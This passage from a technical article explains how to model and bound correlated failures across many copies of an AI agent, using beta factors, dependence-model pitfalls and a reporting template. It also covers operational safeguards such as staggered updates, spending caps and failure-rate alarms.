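exp[−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t)]

The correlation between the two lifetimes is λ₁₂/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂), which is also the probability that both components fail at the same instant.

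Suppose each of two copies breaks down by itself once in 100 days on average, and a shared shock breaks both once in 250 days. The correlation between their lifetimes is 0.17. The chance that both copies last 30 days is 49%, compared with 43% if they had the same individual lifetimes but were independent. The chance that both break down within 30 days is 17% instead of 12%. The shared shock raises both probabilities by the same 5.5 percentage points before rounding, so it helps a job that needs every copy to work and hurts a job that relies on one copy as a backup. Bunching raised fleet B's pass^8 for the same reason.

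In a second version of the model, a shared shock can destroy both components, one or neither. This version suits AI agents better. If two copies of an agent each have a 90% chance of failing when the refund tool changes, and they react independently, both fail 81% of the time and exactly one fails 18% of the time.

Each row of an event list can serve as a stream of shocks, with its own rate and the share of copies it reaches. But the model assumes that shocks arrive at random at a constant rate, which is wrong for leap days. It also assumes that a failed component never recovers, whereas a copy that gets one refund wrong may get the next one right.

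The *beta factor*, written β, is a simpler tool. It is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, explain that if a component fails with probability Q, the shared part is βQ and the independent part is (1 − β)Q. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, two copies fail together with probability

0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

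Independent copies would fail together with probability 0.0001. When failures are rare and shared events disable every copy, β nearly equals the intraclass correlation, which is 0.099 here.

### Where beta factors come from

The best source is a long record of failures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimates common-cause parameters from failure data collected through 2020.

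When data are scarce, engineers score a system's defences against shared failure. Shorthill and colleagues describe one method that adds weighted scores for eight factors, including separation, testing and safety culture, to give a β between 0.001 and 0.3 for hardware. Another method multiplies 19 scores between 0 and 1, with lower scores for stronger defences. One strong defence can therefore produce a low β even if the other 18 are weak. For example, eighteen scores of 0.99 and one of 0.1 give a β of 0.083.

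Software has far fewer recorded common-cause failures than hardware, and redundant components that run identical software contain the same defects. Shorthill and colleagues therefore raise the top of the additive scale from 0.3 to 0.999 for software. Copies of an AI agent similarly share a model, so a value from the hardware scale could be far too low for them.

β has no accepted value for AI agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, estimate it from an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. If each judge errs 10% of the time, this implies a β of about 0.46. The safety standard IEC 61508 expects roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics. They call the comparison indicative because the judges were scoring text, not auditing agents. They also say that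 nobody can yet estimate how much a shared model, a shared tool layer and a shared host each contribute.

Other researchers do not assume a single value. Tunctürk and colleagues vary a similar factor from 0 to 1. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) treat the correlation between agents' failures as something to measure in each setting.

A single value of β probably couldn't work for every fleet, because β depends on the events and, as He and Yu stress, on shared tools and data as well as the model. Two companies could run the same model and have very different values. A new model release could also change the value before anyone had collected enough failures to estimate it.

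Without an accepted value, an operator can calculate a range. For two copies that each fail 1% of the time:

| β | Basis | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent failures | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | Top of the IEC 61508 range for diverse electronics | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | The example above | 0.0011 |
| 0.46 | Ghanem and Al-Bander's figure for AI judges | 0.0046 |
| 1 | Every failure shared | 0.01 |

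The answer varies by a factor of 100. But in Tunctürk and colleagues' system, where three different models vote, moving the factor from 0 to 1 raised the upper estimate of the system's failure probability only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The change was small because they defined shared failures as a fraction of the best model's failures, and that model rarely failed.

### How more data can make an estimate worse

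A beta factor allows only one kind of bad day, on which every copy fails. Real bad days can look different, and data on pairs of copies won't reveal it. These three fleets all have an average failure rate of 1.36% and an intraclass correlation of 0.24:

| Fleet | Ordinary days | Bad days | Days when at least half the fleet fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1% fail | 90% fail, one day in 250 | One in 250 |
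| Beta-factor model fitted to B | 1% fail | All fail, one day in 310 | One in 310 |
| C | None fail | 25% fail, one day in 18 | None |

The beta-factor model is a fair description of B and a terrible one of C.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that collecting more data on single agents and pairs can make a lower limit on the chance that all the agents succeed less reliable. Suppose an analyst fits a dependence model to their success rates, uses it to calculate that chance, and subtracts a margin for sampling error. If the model has the wrong shape and its answer is too high, more data doesn't reduce that error, but it does shrink the margin, in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. With enough data, the margin becomes smaller than the error, and the supposed lower limit is almost always above the true value.

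They demonstrated this with three simulated components. Each succeeds 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A standard model, the Gaussian copula, puts the chance that all three succeed at 39.2%. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed another pattern with identical rates for singles and pairs, in which the true chance is 33.0%. They then counted how often a 95% lower limit from the standard model was at or below the truth:

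| Missions | Data that fit the model | Data with the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

Their remedy puts a lower limit on the chance that every agent succeeds, without choosing a dependence model. The analyst records which agents succeed on each mission, counts how often each agent and each group succeeds, and puts a confidence interval around every count. A computer then searches all the joint patterns that fit those intervals and reports the lowest chance it finds. In the simulation's 1,600 trials, this limit never exceeded the true chance.

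Testing only small groups of agents supports a weaker claim. In 717 real missions with four agents, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. Using the rates for single agents and pairs, the method guaranteed only 24.6%. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the guarantee to 41.2%.

Single-agent success rates alone may not guarantee that all the agents ever succeed on the same mission. If four agents each succeed on 75% of missions, each could fail on a different quarter of them, leaving no mission on which all four succeed.

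To bound the risk of mass failure, the analyst searches for the highest chance that all copies fail. A tester who runs every copy under the same events doesn't need this search, because they can count the mass failures directly. The bounds are most useful when a supplier has tested copies only in small groups.

### The conditions behind a bound

The remedy requires no assumption about how the agents depend on one another, but it requires missions to be independent draws from the same mix, and a common shock breaks that condition. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked whether failures close together in time in their four-hour campaign were related, and found a design effect of at most 1.15. Even a design effect of 1.5 would have lowered their guarantees by no more than 2.7 percentage points.

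That is a reasonable check for drift during the four hours, but it can't detect differences between days. If missions on the same day had an intraclass correlation of 0.24, the design effect for 717 missions would be about 173, and they would provide about as much information as four independent missions.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also offer a certificate for teams that check results as they arrive and stop when the results look good. Each success raises a running score and each failure lowers it, and the team may certify the system once the score reaches 20. If the probability of the next success, given all earlier results, never exceeds the target rate, the chance of a false certificate is at most 5%.

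In their example of this condition failing, one coin toss decides whether every mission succeeds or every mission fails. The average success rate is 50%, but half the time the team sees eight successes in a row and wrongly certifies a higher rate. A test on a single day can mislead in the same way.

Each certificate applies only to the mix of missions, the model versions and the arrangement of agents in the test. A certificate for a fleet should also name the states of the world it covers.

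### A reporting template

This template uses the invented refund test, in which 50 copies met each of seven faults:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Model release, instruction file and tool versions |
| Time and place | March 3, 9 a.m. to 1 p.m., one sandbox |
| Choice of events | Seven faults, chosen by hand before the first run |
| Runs | 50 copies per fault, with the same 50 refund requests |
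| Definition of failure | Wrong amount paid, or customer misinformed |
| Definition of mass failure | At least 25 of 50 copies fail |
| No fault | 1 failure in 50 |
| Results by event | Full table, from 1 to 47 failures in 50 |
| Worst event | Switch to cents with the old tool description, 94% failed |
| Repeat of the worst event | Different receipt wording, 44 of 50 failed |
| Spread between events | Standard deviation of 33 percentage points |
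| Frequencies in deployment | Unknown for five of the seven faults |
| Intraclass correlation in deployment | No estimate, because frequencies are missing |
| Limit on the rate of mass failures | None, because the events aren't a random sample |
| Interaction | Copies ran separately, so overload and contagion remain untested |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, instructions, tools or mix of work |

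The two entries without a number are as useful as the rest, because they keep readers from treating the average of seven chosen faults as a forecast. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest rerunning an assessment whenever the model, prompt or mix of work changes, and using the result to decide whether to release the new version. A fleet operator can do the same with this table.

### Judging someone else's claim

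Suppose a supplier reports a 99.9% success rate over 10,000 runs and concludes that a mass failure is extremely unlikely. The runs turn out to be 200 tasks, repeated 50 times each, in one sandbox over a weekend. A buyer can ask:

- How many different events did the runs cover? The supplier tested one set of shared conditions, so the 10,000 runs give no estimate of ρ.
- Did every copy in a group meet the same event, or did each run draw its own fault?
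- Who chose the events, and when? A list written after the first results may leave out the awkward ones.
- Where are the results for each event?
- If there were no mass failures, what is the upper limit, and did the supplier draw the events at random?
- Does the conclusion depend on a beta factor or another dependence model? If so, the supplier should show the result for other models that fit the same data.
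- Did the copies run together, at the size of the real fleet and with realistic staff and services?
- What has changed since the test?

If the supplier can't answer the first question, the claim may still be good evidence about how one copy handles ordinary work.

### Protection against events nobody listed

Some events will be missing from any list, so an operator also needs safeguards that work without knowing the cause in advance.

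Staggered updates are the simplest events to test. If 50 copies of an agent receive a new model first and each handles one task, an update that raises the failure rate from 1% to 10% will cause at least three failures 89% of the time. At the 1% rate, three or more failures would occur only about 1% of the time.

Staggering can't help with a date or a news event. For dates, the operator can keep a few test copies running with their clocks set a week ahead, but there is no equivalent for news.

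A limit on simultaneous action caps what the whole fleet can do in a given period. Suppose the fleet makes 500 refunds an hour, averaging $40, and the payment system holds for approval any refund that would push the hourly total above $30,000. If a unit error multiplies every refund by 100, the average payment becomes $4,000. If the hourly total starts at zero, the system would let through about seven refunds of that size in less than a minute and hold the eighth.

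The cap has to be enforced outside the copies, since a copy that confuses dollars and cents may misread its own limit. A real recall could push valid refunds over the cap and make customers wait. The cap would also miss the opposite error, because refunds of 40 cents never reach $30,000.

An alarm on the share of copies failing can catch errors in both directions. Suppose 1,000 copies each do one task an hour and 1% of tasks normally fail. An alarm that checks every ten minutes for at least ten failures would go off by chance about once in two years. After the switch to cents, if half the copies were handling refunds and 94% of those refunds went wrong, there would be ten failures in about 80 seconds.

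That works only if something detects the failures. The payment tool records a 54-cent refund as a success, so the alarm needs an independent check, such as comparing each payment with the price on the order. If the operator relies on customers' complaints, the alarm may come days late. The operator should also decide beforehand what happens when the alarm goes off, since pausing the fleet can leave work half done.

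The records used for the alarm also give daily failure rates, with each kind of day appearing as often as it does in deployment, which a hand-made test can't provide. The operator can use these rates to estimate the between-state variance in deployment, as long as the agent and its work stay much the same. After a year without a mass failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate of mass failures is 0.8% of days, or about three days a year.
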